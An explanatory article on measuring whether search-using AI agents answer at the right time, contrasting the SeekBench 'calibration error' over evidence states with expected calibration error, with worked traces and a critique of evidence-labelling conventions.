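# Calibration error as a measure of whether AI agents answer at the right time

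## Deciding when to answer, and two meanings of calibration error

Calibration error (CE) measures how well an AI agent times its answers. An agent here is a language model that works over several turns, calling tools such as web search before it gives a final answer. It can answer before it has found any support, or find what it needs and fail to use it. CE combines both faults into one number by comparing when the agent answered with when it should have. Many papers also use the name for an older quantity, the expected calibration error (ECE), which concerns how sure a model says it is.

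### One trace, turn by turn

We can judge an agent's timing from its trace, the full record of one run on one question. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, represent a trace as a sequence of turns. Every turn before the last contains reasoning, a search query and the evidence that came back, and the last contains reasoning and an answer.

In an invented trace, an agent is asked "What is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?" In turn 1 it searches for the architect and finds a passage that names Jørn Utzon, a Dane, but doesn't give his birthplace. In turn 2 it searches for Utzon's early life. The results mix information about several family members, and one passage places the Utzons in Aalborg, where Jørn's father worked at a shipyard. In turn 3 the agent narrows the query to Jørn and finds a biography that says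 he was born in Copenhagen in 1918. In turn 4 it answers "Copenhagen".

After each result, the agent could search again, give a final answer, or stop without one (abstain). Some agents abstain by saying "I don't know", and others because they run out of permitted searches. After turn 1, any answer would have been a guess. After turn 2, Aalborg looked like the answer, but it was wrong. The agent had good evidence, meaning evidence that is both clear and sufficient to answer the question, only after turn 3.

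More searching is not always safer either. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, raised the number of search turns they allowed OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while the cost per correct response kept climbing. On questions with no answer, where the model should abstain, it did so less reliably the more it could search.

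### Why final accuracy does not grade the choice

Suppose the agent had answered "Copenhagen" right after turn 1, reasoning that a Danish architect probably comes from the capital. Exact-match scoring, which only checks the final answer against a reference answer, would give that guess full marks, the same score as the trace in which the agent waited to answer until it found the biography.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) measured the problem with small artificial tasks. Each task gave Qwen3-32B a table missing one decisive field, which a single tool call would have supplied. In 21 of 64 cases the model gave a firm answer without making the call. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by accident. Accuracy was therefore 54 out of 64 (84%), although only 43 responses (67%) were supported by what the model had seen. The near-even split between right and wrong guesses is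 largely due to the design, which paired every table with one hidden value that made the guess right and another that made it wrong. In ordinary search the split could be anything, and it can't be determined from accuracy alone.

The gap can be larger on less artificial material. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reran AI agents on the same problems with the evidence withdrawn, and again with the evidence changed to favour a different answer. Claude agents were 95% accurate, but only 41% accurate when a correct answer counted only if the agent also reacted to both changes to the evidence. Two of the six agents tested answered every problem correctly but had the lowest scores on the stricter measure, though six agents are too few to support a reliable ranking.

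Accuracy also cannot show what made an agent stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes failed, and compared two arrangements. In one, the prompt told the agent that it had eight actions. In the other, the software running the agent forced an answer after the agent had judged five results in a row useless. Qwen3-8B's success rates were nearly identical, 0.464 and 0.474. Zhang and colleagues then doubled the budget to sixteen actions. On a failing source, agents that knew their budget answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, which showed that they had been answering at the deadline. They made about twice as many tool calls without succeeding more often. Under the forced rule, Qwen3-8B answered at the same point as before.

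Exact match gives zero to both wrong answers and abstentions, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, which is more than abstaining does. An agent trained on that score learns to guess. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with exact match as its reward and tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted. Before training, it abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, that share had dropped to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

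### Expected calibration error: stated confidence against correctness

One established way to measure more than accuracy is to ask the model how confident it is. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, uses a prompt that requires a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer. This number is the model's stated confidence. In the older sense of the word, a model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other level.

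ECE measures the departure from that ideal. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain, it needs two inputs per answer: a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The evaluator sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

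Here *N* is the total number of answers, |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*, acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is their average stated confidence. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

Suppose an agent has answered 20 questions, stating a confidence of 0.30 on eight of them and 0.90 on the other twelve. With two bins, split at 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

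| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 8 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| 0.5 and above | 12 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. The agent was underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, and the two errors add up instead of cancelling because the formula takes absolute values.

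Suppose the agent, which got 13 of the 20 answers right, had instead stated a confidence of 0.65 for every answer. All the answers would fall into the upper bin, where the average confidence and the share correct would both be 0.65. The ECE would drop from 0.17 to exactly zero, even though the stated confidences would no longer show which answers were shaky.

The loss matters when someone acts on the confidence. Suppose the operator releases only answers with a confidence of at least 0.7. With the original statements, the agent answers 12 questions, gets nine right, and holds back the eight on which it would have been right only half the time. With the constant 0.65, it holds back all 20. If the threshold is lowered to 0.6, it releases all 20. No threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because every answer has the same confidence.

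Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace the distinction between calibration and refinement to work by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. In the usual example, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes, more refined forecasts would let people fit their decisions to their own needs.

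In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) attached a small judge model to Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning. After each search, the judge scored whether the agent could safely stop and answer. The trained judge had a worse ECE than the untrained one (0.291 against 0.118), but it was better at ranking moments when stopping was safe above moments when it was not. On 800 test questions, the trained judge stopped the agent early 69 times, 42 of them when a correct answer was available. Luo found no threshold at which the untrained judge was precise enough to use, and with the fallback setting it stopped the agent once, wrongly. The trained judge's 27 bad stops are too many to justify deploying it, but choosing by ECE would have meant picking the untrained judge, which was useless for deciding when to stop.

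### Calibration error: the decision itself

Shao and colleagues introduced CE in September 2025 with SeekBench, a benchmark that examines the traces of search agents step by step. They published the work in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference.

CE compares an agent's behaviour with a reference policy, which is a rule for when to answer. In SeekBench, the rule is to answer if and only if the evidence is good. Calculating CE requires a label for how good the evidence was at each turn and a record of whether the agent answered at that turn. CE doesn't use stated confidence, so an agent's CE would be the same whether it reported 99% confidence every time or never mentioned confidence.

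The two measures can therefore give opposite results. Suppose an agent answers every question after one hasty search, before it has good evidence, and reports 30% confidence each time. If 30% of its answers are right, its ECE is zero, but every answer counts against it under CE because it answered too early.

Readers have to check the formula to know which quantity a paper means by "calibration error". ECE uses confidence bins, while the measure from SeekBench uses evidence labels and answer rates. *Video-Browser* (2025), which tests agents that search for and watch online videos, defines "Calibration Error (CE)" with the binned formula for ECE, using five bins. *LoHoSearch* also defines ECE in an appendix titled "Calibration Error".

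### Three ways to mistime an answer

**Overconfident answering** is giving a final answer without good evidence. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a search agent asked "Who developed the CPU?" might confidently reply "John von Neumann" and earn full credit. GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model, declined to answer. Its stated reason was that the information mentioned von Neumann and J. Presper Eckert but didn't identify a single developer. "Overconfident" here describes the act of answering, so an agent that answers without good evidence is overconfident even if it adds "I am only 10% sure" or its answer turns out to be right.

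**Overcautious abstention** means giving no final answer despite having found good evidence. In the Utzon trace, an agent would make this error if it read the biography in turn 3 and then either reported that it could not establish the birthplace or kept searching until its budget ran out.

An agent that never answers is not necessarily overcautious. Zhang and colleagues show a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a broken search tool, called every result irrelevant, and kept searching until its budget ran out. It never had good evidence, so this was not overcautious abstention. Answering may still have been better. On 284 questions where the tool had returned five useless results in a row, the same model was right 114 times when forced to answer from what it already knew. Under a reference policy that requires retrieved evidence, the agent should not have given any of those 114 answers.

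**Late answering** is continuing to search after good evidence has arrived, and then answering. Shao and colleagues describe an agent called ReSearch that was asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. An early result named the comedian Jack Dee as winner of the first series, in March 2001. The agent wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, ran more searches, and then answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues count the answer as correct and the extra searches as unnecessary. However, the 2001 series ran on the BBC and Channel 4, and Channel 5 took over the programme only in 2011, so the agent's doubt had some basis. Anyone who shares that doubt would not call the first result good evidence or the answer late.

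Late answers are common, and most of them waste only time and money. On 200 questions, Luo had a separate answering step propose an answer at each point where Search-R1 could have stopped, without showing the proposal to the agent. Of the agent's 523 searches, 143 (27%) came when the proposed answer was already correct. These searches fell on 70 questions. In 60 of them, the agent's final answer was also right, so the extra searching was merely wasteful. In the other ten, the agent's final answer was wrong even though the answering step had proposed a correct one earlier. The 27% probably overstates how often the agent ignored good evidence, because the answering step was right on 18.5% of the questions before any search, when there was no retrieved evidence to ignore.

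## How to compute the calibration error of answer decisions

The two inputs to CE, the evidence labels and the record of when the agent answered, fit in a table with one row per turn. Computing CE from this table only requires counting, although the published formula looks more complicated.

SeekBench grades the evidence from 0 to 2 and calls this grade the evidence state. The evidence gets one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient, so evidence in state 2 is good. A person or a language model has to assign these grades, and their mistakes carry over into the calibration error.

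### The formula, symbol by symbol

Shao and colleagues define an error for each trace and then average over all traces:

$$\mathrm{CE}_i = \sum_{k=0}^{2} P(E_{i,t}=k)\,\bigl|P(\text{answer}_{i,t}=1 \mid E_{i,t}=k) - \pi(k)\bigr|$$

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}_i$$

- *i* numbers the traces, and *N* is the total number of traces.
- *t* numbers the turns within a trace.
- *E<sub>i,t</sub>* is the evidence state at turn *t* of trace *i*, and *k* stands for each value it can take: 0, 1 or 2.
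- *P*(*E<sub>i,t</sub>* = *k*) is the share of the trace's turns that are in state *k*.
- *P*(answer<sub>*i,t*</sub> = 1 | *E<sub>i,t</sub>* = *k*) is the answer rate in state *k*. Of the turns in that state, it is the share at which the agent gave its final answer.
- π(*k*) is the reference policy. It is 1 for state 2, where the agent should answer, and 0 for states 0 and 1, where it should not.

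For each state, the evaluator takes the gap between how often the agent answered and how often it should have, and multiplies it by how common the state was. The error for the trace is the sum of the three products. The formula does not establish whether "answer if and only if the evidence is good" is the right rule, and it would work with a different one.

If a trace never enters some state, the answer rate for that state is zero divided by zero. The state's weight is zero, so the term should be zero, but many programs will return "not a number", which makes the average unusable. Missing states are common because a trace with one turn always lacks two of the three.

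### Why CE is an error rate

The formula resembles the one for ECE in its use of weights and absolute gaps. But ECE compares a stated probability, such as 0.7, with a frequency. In CE the reference policy is always 0 or 1, which makes the formula much simpler.

Take a state in which the agent should not answer. The gap is then just the answer rate, and multiplying it by the share of turns in that state gives the share of all turns that were in that state *and* had an answer. In state 2, the gap is 1 minus the answer rate, which is the rate of not answering. The three terms therefore reduce to two:

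$$\mathrm{CE}_i = P(\text{answer},\, E<2) + P(\text{no answer},\, E=2)$$

This is the share of turns at which the agent made the wrong decision:

| | Agent answers | Agent doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 or 1 | Wrong: the answer is premature | Right |
| State 2 | Right | Wrong: the agent holds back |

A CE of 0.30 means that in the average trace, the agent decided wrongly at 30% of its turns. The absolute value signs only fix the sign, because an answer rate is always between 0 and 1. The difference between states 0 and 1 doesn't affect CE, so an evaluator who only wants CE can skip the three-point scale and just judge whether the evidence was good at each turn.

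Every wrong decision also raises the CE, and no later decision can offset it, whereas errors within an ECE bin can cancel out.

CE adds the two kinds of wrong decision together, so it can stay almost the same when an agent shifts from one kind to the other. *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the decisions of search agents into the same four cells but reports the two errors as separate rates. Over-search means searching despite having enough information, and under-search means answering without enough. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several passages, the over-search rate fell from 0.423 for questions that needed two supporting passages to 0.100 for those that needed five or more, while the under-search rate rose from 0.399 to 0.700. The errors went from nearly even to mostly under-search, yet the sum of the two rates only fell from 0.82 to 0.80.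 These rates aren't identical to the two terms of CE, because the paper judges sufficiency by whether the agent could answer correctly.

The same paper also penalizes a wrong answer more than it penalizes each search. CE gives one turn of needless searching the same weight as one unsupported answer.

### Four traces worked by hand

Four short invented traces show how the calculation behaves. The table lists the agent's state *before* each action. The first state is always 0 because the agent hasn't retrieved anything yet.

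| Trace | State before each action | What the agent does | Wrong turns | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | 0, 2 | Answers at turn 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Premature | 0 | Answers at turn 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Late | 0, 2, 2, 2 | Answers at turn 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Withheld | 0, 1, 2, 2 | Never answers | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |

In the timely trace, the agent searches when it has no evidence and answers as soon as it has good evidence. In the premature trace, it answers without searching. In the late trace, one search is enough, but the agent searches twice more before answering, so its decisions at turns 2 and 3 are wrong. In the withheld trace, the agent has good evidence from turn 3 on but doesn't use it.

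The original formula gives the same results. In the late trace, a quarter of the turns are in state 0, where the agent never answers, so that term is zero. The other three quarters are in state 2, where it answers once in three turns. The gap there is 2/3, so the calibration error is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5.

Averaging the four errors gives a CE of (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.50.

CE is averaged over traces, so every question has the same weight. Pooling all the turns gives a reasonable but different statistic, in which a trace of twenty turns has twenty times the weight of a trace of one. The agent made 5 wrong decisions in 11 turns, so the pooled figure is 5/11, or about 0.45. An evaluator who computes answer rates for the whole data set before applying the formula will get this pooled figure instead of CE, perhaps without noticing.

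### What fixed strategies would score

A score of 0.50 can be judged against the baseline set by a fixed strategy, which is a rule that ignores the evidence. The simplest fixed strategy is never to answer.

Its score follows from the error-rate formula. The turns in state 2 at which the agent doesn't answer are all the turns in state 2, minus those at which it does. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{CE} = P(E=2) + P(\text{answer},\, E<2) - P(\text{answer},\, E=2)$$

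where each *P* is now a share of turns within a trace, averaged over the traces. In the example, the turns in state 2 make up 1/2, 0, 3/4 and 1/2 of the four traces, which averages 0.4375. Premature answers contribute 0.25, and well-timed answers subtract 0.1875. The total is 0.50, as before.

An agent that never answers has no premature or well-timed answers, so only the first term remains. On the same evidence, its CE would be 0.4375, which is better than that of the agent in the example, even though that agent gave two of its three answers with good evidence.

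The agent scores worse than never answering because each turn is weighted by 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of turns in its trace. A trace has at most one final answer, so answering changes that trace's error by 1/*T*. The premature answer came in a one-turn trace and adds 1 to the total before averaging, while the well-timed answers came in traces of two and four turns and subtract only 1/2 and 1/4. An agent beats never answering only if its well-timed answers subtract more than its premature ones add, and premature answers tend to come in short traces, where each turn has the most weight. If the turns are pooled instead, the agent does better than never answering, because it was wrong at 5 of 11 turns and never answering would be wrong at 6.

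The 0.4375 baseline is worth reporting, but it makes silence look somewhat better than it would be in practice. It comes from keeping the recorded evidence the same and changing every answer to silence, but two of the traces stop early because the agent answered. An agent that never answered would have kept searching. With a budget of four turns, and if good evidence stays good, the timely trace would become 0, 2, 2, 2 and its error under silence would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Nobody knows what more searching would have found in the premature trace, so its error could be anything from 0 to 0.75. The CE of never answering would then be between 0.50 and 0.69, no better than the agent's.

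Another fixed strategy is to cap the number of searches. Zhang and colleagues, who gave agents unreliable search tools, scored such caps on finished runs. They went back to a given point in the run, forced an answer there, and counted the result as the cap's. If the agent had already answered by then, they used its own outcome. They compared task success, but the same method works for CE, where it requires only the evidence states, not the forced answers.

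Suppose the cap forces an answer at turn 2:

- The timely trace stays as it was, with an error of 0.
- The premature trace also stays as it was, with an error of 1, because the agent answered before the cap applied.
- The late trace now ends at turn 2 with good evidence, so its error drops to 0.
- The withheld trace ends at turn 2 in state 1, which makes one wrong turn out of two, or 0.5.

The CE is 0.375. A fixed limit of one search would have timed these answers better than the agent did. The four traces are invented, so they are not evidence about real agents, but the same comparison takes only a few lines of code on real data. An agent that times its answers worse than a fixed limit would gains little from its own judgment about when to stop.

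At the opposite extreme, an agent that answers every question before searching has a CE of exactly 1, even if it knows all the answers.

An agent that never finds good evidence and never answers has a perfect CE of 0, because it was right to hold back at every turn. Zhang and colleagues' run of Claude Haiku 4.5 with a broken search tool would score 0 if every result was as useless as the model judged it to be. An agent with a working tool could get the same score by sending queries that had no chance of finding good evidence. CE measures what an agent does with the evidence it has, so a low value means little unless the evaluator also reports how often the agent found good evidence.

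### How useless searching lowers the score

Under the same weighting, a premature answer adds 1/*T* to the error of its trace, so its effect shrinks as the trace gets longer.

Suppose two agents face a question that their search tool can't help with. One guesses immediately, and its error is 1. The other sends the same useless query nine times before making the same guess. It was right not to answer at the first nine turns, so its error is 0.1. Neither agent had any support for its answer, and the second wasted nine searches. If it had searched nineteen times, the most that Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini, its error would have been 0.05.

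Waiting after good evidence has arrived has the opposite effect. If the agent has good evidence from turn *s* onward and answers at turn *T*, it was wrong at every turn from *s* up to the one before the answer:

$$\mathrm{CE}_i = \frac{T-s}{T}$$

An agent that has good evidence from turn 2 but doesn't answer until turn 10 therefore has an error of 0.8, eight times that of the agent that guessed at turn 10 without support. Comparing CE across agents that run for many turns can mislead anyone who considers unsupported answers a more serious fault than slow ones.

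If the slow agent had never answered, one more turn would be wrong, and its error would be 0.9 instead of 0.8. So CE is almost the same for an agent that eventually gives a supported answer and one that never answers. The late and withheld traces in the worked example even tie at 0.5, because good evidence arrived a turn later in the withheld trace.

Fruitless searching before the good evidence arrives also lowers this error. The two needless searches in the late trace give an error of 2/4. If sixteen fruitless searches had come first, the same two would give an error of 2/20. Pooling the turns doesn't solve the problem, because the fruitless turns enlarge the pooled total too. Counting traces instead of turns solves it but loses the information about timing.

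Because of this dilution, the evaluator also has to be strict about what counts as a turn. SeekBench's large-scale evaluation covered 28,493 traces with 283,950 steps, or about ten steps per trace. But a step is smaller than a turn, since one search turn can include three steps (reasoning, a query and a result). A trace with three such turns and a final turn of reasoning and answer has four turns and eleven steps. A premature answer at the end adds 0.25 to the error if the evaluator divides by turns, but only 0.09 if they divide by steps.

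### Which evidence belongs to the final turn

The formula requires an evidence state for every turn, including the one in which the agent answers. But that turn has no search result to grade, so the evaluator has to decide which evidence to assign to it.

The worked example uses the state before each action, so the state at the final turn includes what the agent found earlier. Luo sets up stopping decisions the same way. Each decision point pairs everything the agent has retrieved so far with the action it takes next. There is one decision point before any search and one after each successful retrieval.

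A script can easily make the mistake of pairing a result's grade with the search that produced it, because logs usually store a search together with its result. In the timely trace, the search in turn 1 found good evidence, so the script would put turn 1 in state 2 and count it as wrong because the agent didn't answer there. But the agent hadn't seen that evidence when it decided to search.

The table shows the scores of the four traces under different conventions. The scores in the rows that use the same turn's result depend on the assumption that the last search in the withheld trace also returned good evidence.

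| Evidence state for each turn | Timely | Premature | Late | Withheld | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the action | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| State before the action, leaving out the turn before any search | 0 | No turns left | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Result of the same turn; the final turn takes the previous grade | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Result of the same turn; the final turn gets 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

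CE ranges from 0.44 to 0.94 across the rows, even though the agent behaves identically in all of them. Most changes to an agent would shift CE by much less.

An agent that follows the reference policy has a CE of 0 by SeekBench's definition. The agent in the timely trace follows this policy exactly, so its CE must be 0. Both conventions that use the result of the same turn give it a CE above 0, which rules them out.

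Leaving out the turn before any search passes the test, but then an agent that answers without searching has no turns left to grade, so the score misses the clearest case of a premature answer. Keeping that turn has a smaller drawback. Searching is always the right decision when no evidence has been retrieved, so every trace that opens with a search begins with one correct decision.

CE always counts searching at the first step as correct because it considers only retrieved evidence. *To Search or Not to Search* (Zhang et al.) also counts what the model already knows, and it found that the over-search rate was highest at the first step on all three of its data sets.

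SeekBench's grading prompt covers one search result at a time, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining the grades. Suppose the third search in the withheld trace returns nothing useful. If the earlier evidence still counts, the states are 0, 1, 2, 2 and the error is 0.5. If only the latest result counts, the states are 0, 1, 2, 0 and the error is 0.25. Under the second rule, a useless search would halve the agent's error even though the agent still had the good evidence.

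In the late trace, if the two extra searches return junk and only the latest result counts, the states become 0, 2, 0, 0. The error is still two wrong turns out of four, but one of them is now the final answer, which counts as premature even though the agent had found good evidence three turns earlier. It is safer to regrade everything the agent has retrieved so far after each search. Junk then doesn't lower the grade, but a new passage that contradicts the old ones still can, because it makes the evidence less clear.

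Shao and colleagues have released the code for SeekBench, so anyone who wants to compare a new CE with theirs can run three of these traces to test which convention the code follows. The timely trace should give 0. The premature trace should give 1, and if it is missing from the average, the code leaves out the turn before any search. The withheld trace with a useless third search should give 0.5, and a result of 0.25 means that the code counts only the latest search result.

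## Labelling whether the evidence was good enough

The worked examples assumed the evidence states were labelled correctly. On real traces the labels can be wrong, and CE can then count a sensible search as hesitation, or a guess as a well-timed answer.

### How SeekBench produced its labels

Shao and colleagues had three experts code 190 traces, containing more than 1,800 steps, by hand in three rounds. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, the rate at which two raters agree, corrected for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If two raters each label half the items "good" and agree 90% of the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

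The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.811. Among the language models, GPT-5 came closest to the experts at 0.754, followed by GPT-4.1-mini at 0.731 and the larger GPT-4.1 at 0.693. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 traces, 150 times as many as the experts had coded.

These figures are respectable, but they average over several kinds of label, including the type of reasoning in a step. CE uses only the labels for evidence quality, where agreement could be higher or lower than the average. Kappa also measures only how well raters agree. If both raters judge the evidence against the wrong question, they can agree perfectly and still produce labels that are useless for CE.

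### One search at a time

The grading prompt that Shao and colleagues printed in September 2025 has this problem. It gives the judge one search query and the documents that the query returned. The judge then makes two choices:

- The result is sufficient if the answer to the query seems to be present, and insufficient otherwise.
- The result is clear if it is straightforward and concerns one subject. It is unclear if it is vague or mentions several things that could match the query, such as two films with the same title.

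The judge's prompt includes neither the original question nor the evidence from earlier searches. The judge therefore grades whether a search's results answered that search's query, while CE depends on whether the agent could answer the user's question.

The two differ when a question takes more than one step. In the Utzon trace, the user asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born, and the agent first searches for the architect. The table shows the grades a judge would probably give if it followed the prompt exactly.

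| Turn | Latest result before the action | Grade from the prompt | Good evidence for the user's question? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | No | Searches |
| 2 | A passage that names Utzon | 2 | No | Searches |
| 3 | Mixed results about the Utzon family | 1 | No | Searches |
| 4 | A biography with the birthplace | 2 | Yes | Answers |

The agent made the right decision at every turn, so its error should be 0. But the passage that names Utzon is a clear and sufficient reply to the query "architect of the Sydney Opera House", so turn 2 gets the grade for good evidence. The agent's second search then counts as a mistake under CE, and the error is 0.25. If the evaluator lets a good grade carry over to later turns, turn 3 counts as a mistake too and the error is 0.5.

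A second agent guesses "Copenhagen" right after reading that the architect was a Dane. With the prompt's grades, its states are 0 and 2, it answers in state 2, and its error is 0. With correct labels, its error would be 0.5. The prompt's grades therefore reverse the ranking of the two agents.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the user asks about a film by a particular director, but the agent searches only for the title. If the results describe two films with that title, the judge should grade them as unclear, even though the original question would have shown which film the user meant.

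How much this matters depends on the questions and on how the agent searches. Three of SeekBench's seven question sets need only one step, so the first query is often close to the user's question. The other four need several steps. An agent that uses the whole question as its query gets roughly correct labels, but one that breaks the question into parts gets "good" labels too early, and CE then penalizes it for continuing to search.

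All of this is based on the prompt as printed. The prompt in the released code may differ, so anyone who wants to reuse the labels should check it. In either case, a simple fix is to give the judge the original question and everything the agent has retrieved so far. The 2025 paper's prompt for grading the agent's *reasoning* already includes the original question and the search results. The 2026 version by Shao and colleagues also uses a language model as judge.

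### Questions removed before scoring

Shao and colleagues also removed some questions from their question sets, which limits what their CE covers. They removed questions they describe as ambiguous or unanswerable, where an agent's speculative answer earned full credit but GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer and gave a good reason, as with the question about the developer of the CPU. They also removed questions that agents got right without searching, since the answers were probably in the models' training data.

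The published CE therefore tests whether agents wait while evidence is missing, but only on questions where good evidence should exist somewhere. It doesn't test whether they abstain on unanswerable questions, which real users also ask.

The first filter makes sense for accuracy because it keeps lucky guesses from earning credit. It isn't necessary for CE, which doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. It may even make CE a worse measure, because it removes questions that an agent answered without support, and CE should count those premature answers.

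An evaluator who wants to test abstention can put unanswerable questions back in, but should score them separately. An answer that the agent made up after a long search would barely change CE, so the share of unanswerable questions that the agent answered is more informative.

### Checking each fact the question requires

Another way to judge sufficiency is to list the facts that an answer depends on and check whether the agent has found each one. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) bases a stopping rule on this idea. Before the search starts, HALT needs a list of claims, one for each step of the question. After every search, a small verifier model compares the new sentences with each claim and labels each pair as a match, a partial match or no match. HALT keeps the best label for each claim and stops the agent once every claim has a match.

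The same check could supply labels for CE. Evidence would count as good once every claim has a match. The Utzon question needs two claims, one about who designed the building and one about where that person was born. After the first search, only the first claim has a match, so the evidence isn't good yet and the agent is right to keep searching.

Roh and Han's results suggest that partial success is common. With an agent running on Qwen2.5-3B, at least one claim had a match after the first search on 77% of questions from HotpotQA, 73% from 2WikiMultihopQA and 42% from MuSiQue. Sometimes that search had covered everything, so these figures are high but only a rough upper bound on how often SeekBench's prompt would lead to incomplete evidence being labelled sufficient.

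The larger Qwen2.5-7B agent often stopped too early. When it stopped on its own, at least one claim still had no match on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions. To test whether these stops were premature, Roh and Han made the agent continue until every claim had a match or it had used eight searches. They then had one fixed model answer from the retrieved text. On the 511 HotpotQA questions with such stops, the model's accuracy rose from 16.2% at the original stop to 32.3%. Always using all eight searches gave slightly lower accuracy, 31.1%. The gain was 26.2 percentage points where the agent reached full coverage and 2.7 where it did not, which is good evidence that coverage matters and that the benefit didn't come from extra searching alone.

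The 51% probably still overstates the problem. On 43% of those 511 questions, the agent never reached full coverage, although the search pool contained the supporting passages. The agent may have failed to find them, or the verifier may have failed to recognize them.

Roh and Han also tried a simpler repair, a judge given the question and all the evidence together. They asked an untrained 3B model whether the evidence was sufficient and stopped the agent at the first confident yes. On HotpotQA this judge stopped the agent on 43% of questions, often too soon, and the resulting answers scored 1.9 points lower than HALT's on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. A trained judge modelled on SIM-RAG, a 2025 method that scores sufficiency as a whole, almost never stopped the agent. A stronger model might do better than either, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a judge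 with the right inputs gives the right labels. Roh and Han name the "sufficient context" of Joren and colleagues (2025) as the closest idea to theirs, though it is used to decide when a model should abstain and to diagnose hallucination, not to control a search loop.

HALT has weaknesses of its own as a source of labels:

- **It needs the right claims.** HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA come with annotations of the supporting facts. Without them, a model has to guess the claims from the question. The guessed entities matched the annotated ones with an F1 of 0.70 on 2WikiMultihopQA but only 0.46 on HotpotQA. When none of them matched, HALT never stopped the agent. Used as a label, it would then stay at "not good" for the whole trace, and CE would count even a well-supported answer as premature.
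- **It can find matches that aren't there.** Roh and Han swapped in the claims of a different question. The verifier still found a match for all of them on 3.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and on 19.6% of HotpotQA questions. Because HALT keeps the best label so far, one false match lasts for the rest of the trace.
- **It rarely finds full coverage in open search.** When the agent searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small pool, the share of HotpotQA questions with full coverage fell from 67.6% to 6.4%. Part of that drop is real, since accuracy also fell, from 30.6% to 10.9%. But with so few turns in state 2, CE does little more than count premature answers, and never answering would score close to 0.

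All these agents ran on small models, so the rates of early stopping may not carry over to stronger ones.

### Evidence that looks good and is false

Retrieved text can contain a clear and direct answer that is wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks built around this problem. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificate and delivery records, which point to Brindle Components. The second version of the task adds only one document, a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication.

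That one document cut the accuracy of four strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%.

*DRNOISE* tested agents rather than judges of evidence, but SeekBench's prompt would probably fail on the same documents. The trade review is clear, concerns one subject and seems to contain the answer, so it would be graded as good evidence. A delivery record doesn't state the answer, so it would count as insufficient when the query names both conditions. An agent that believed the review at once would then get a perfect CE, while one that went on to check the records would get a worse CE.

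*DRNOISE* contains a stricter definition that avoids this. Let *H<sub>t</sub>* be everything the agent has retrieved after *t* searches, and let 𝒜(*H<sub>t</sub>*) be the set of answers that are compatible with the true records in it. The evidence identifies the answer when

$$|\mathcal{A}(H_t)| = 1$$

that is, when only one possible answer is left. The trade review is not a true record, so it doesn't count towards this.

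To apply the definition, the evaluator has to know which records are true, and usually only someone who built the task does. A script can then do much of the labelling. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the model judge with a deterministic test of what the agent searched, fetched and cited. For CE, a script could mark the evidence as good once the agent has fetched every document on a prepared list. Such labels are repeatable and take little effort, but they miss cases where the agent finds the same facts on another page. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for a related property, whether the information an agent retrieved is complete.

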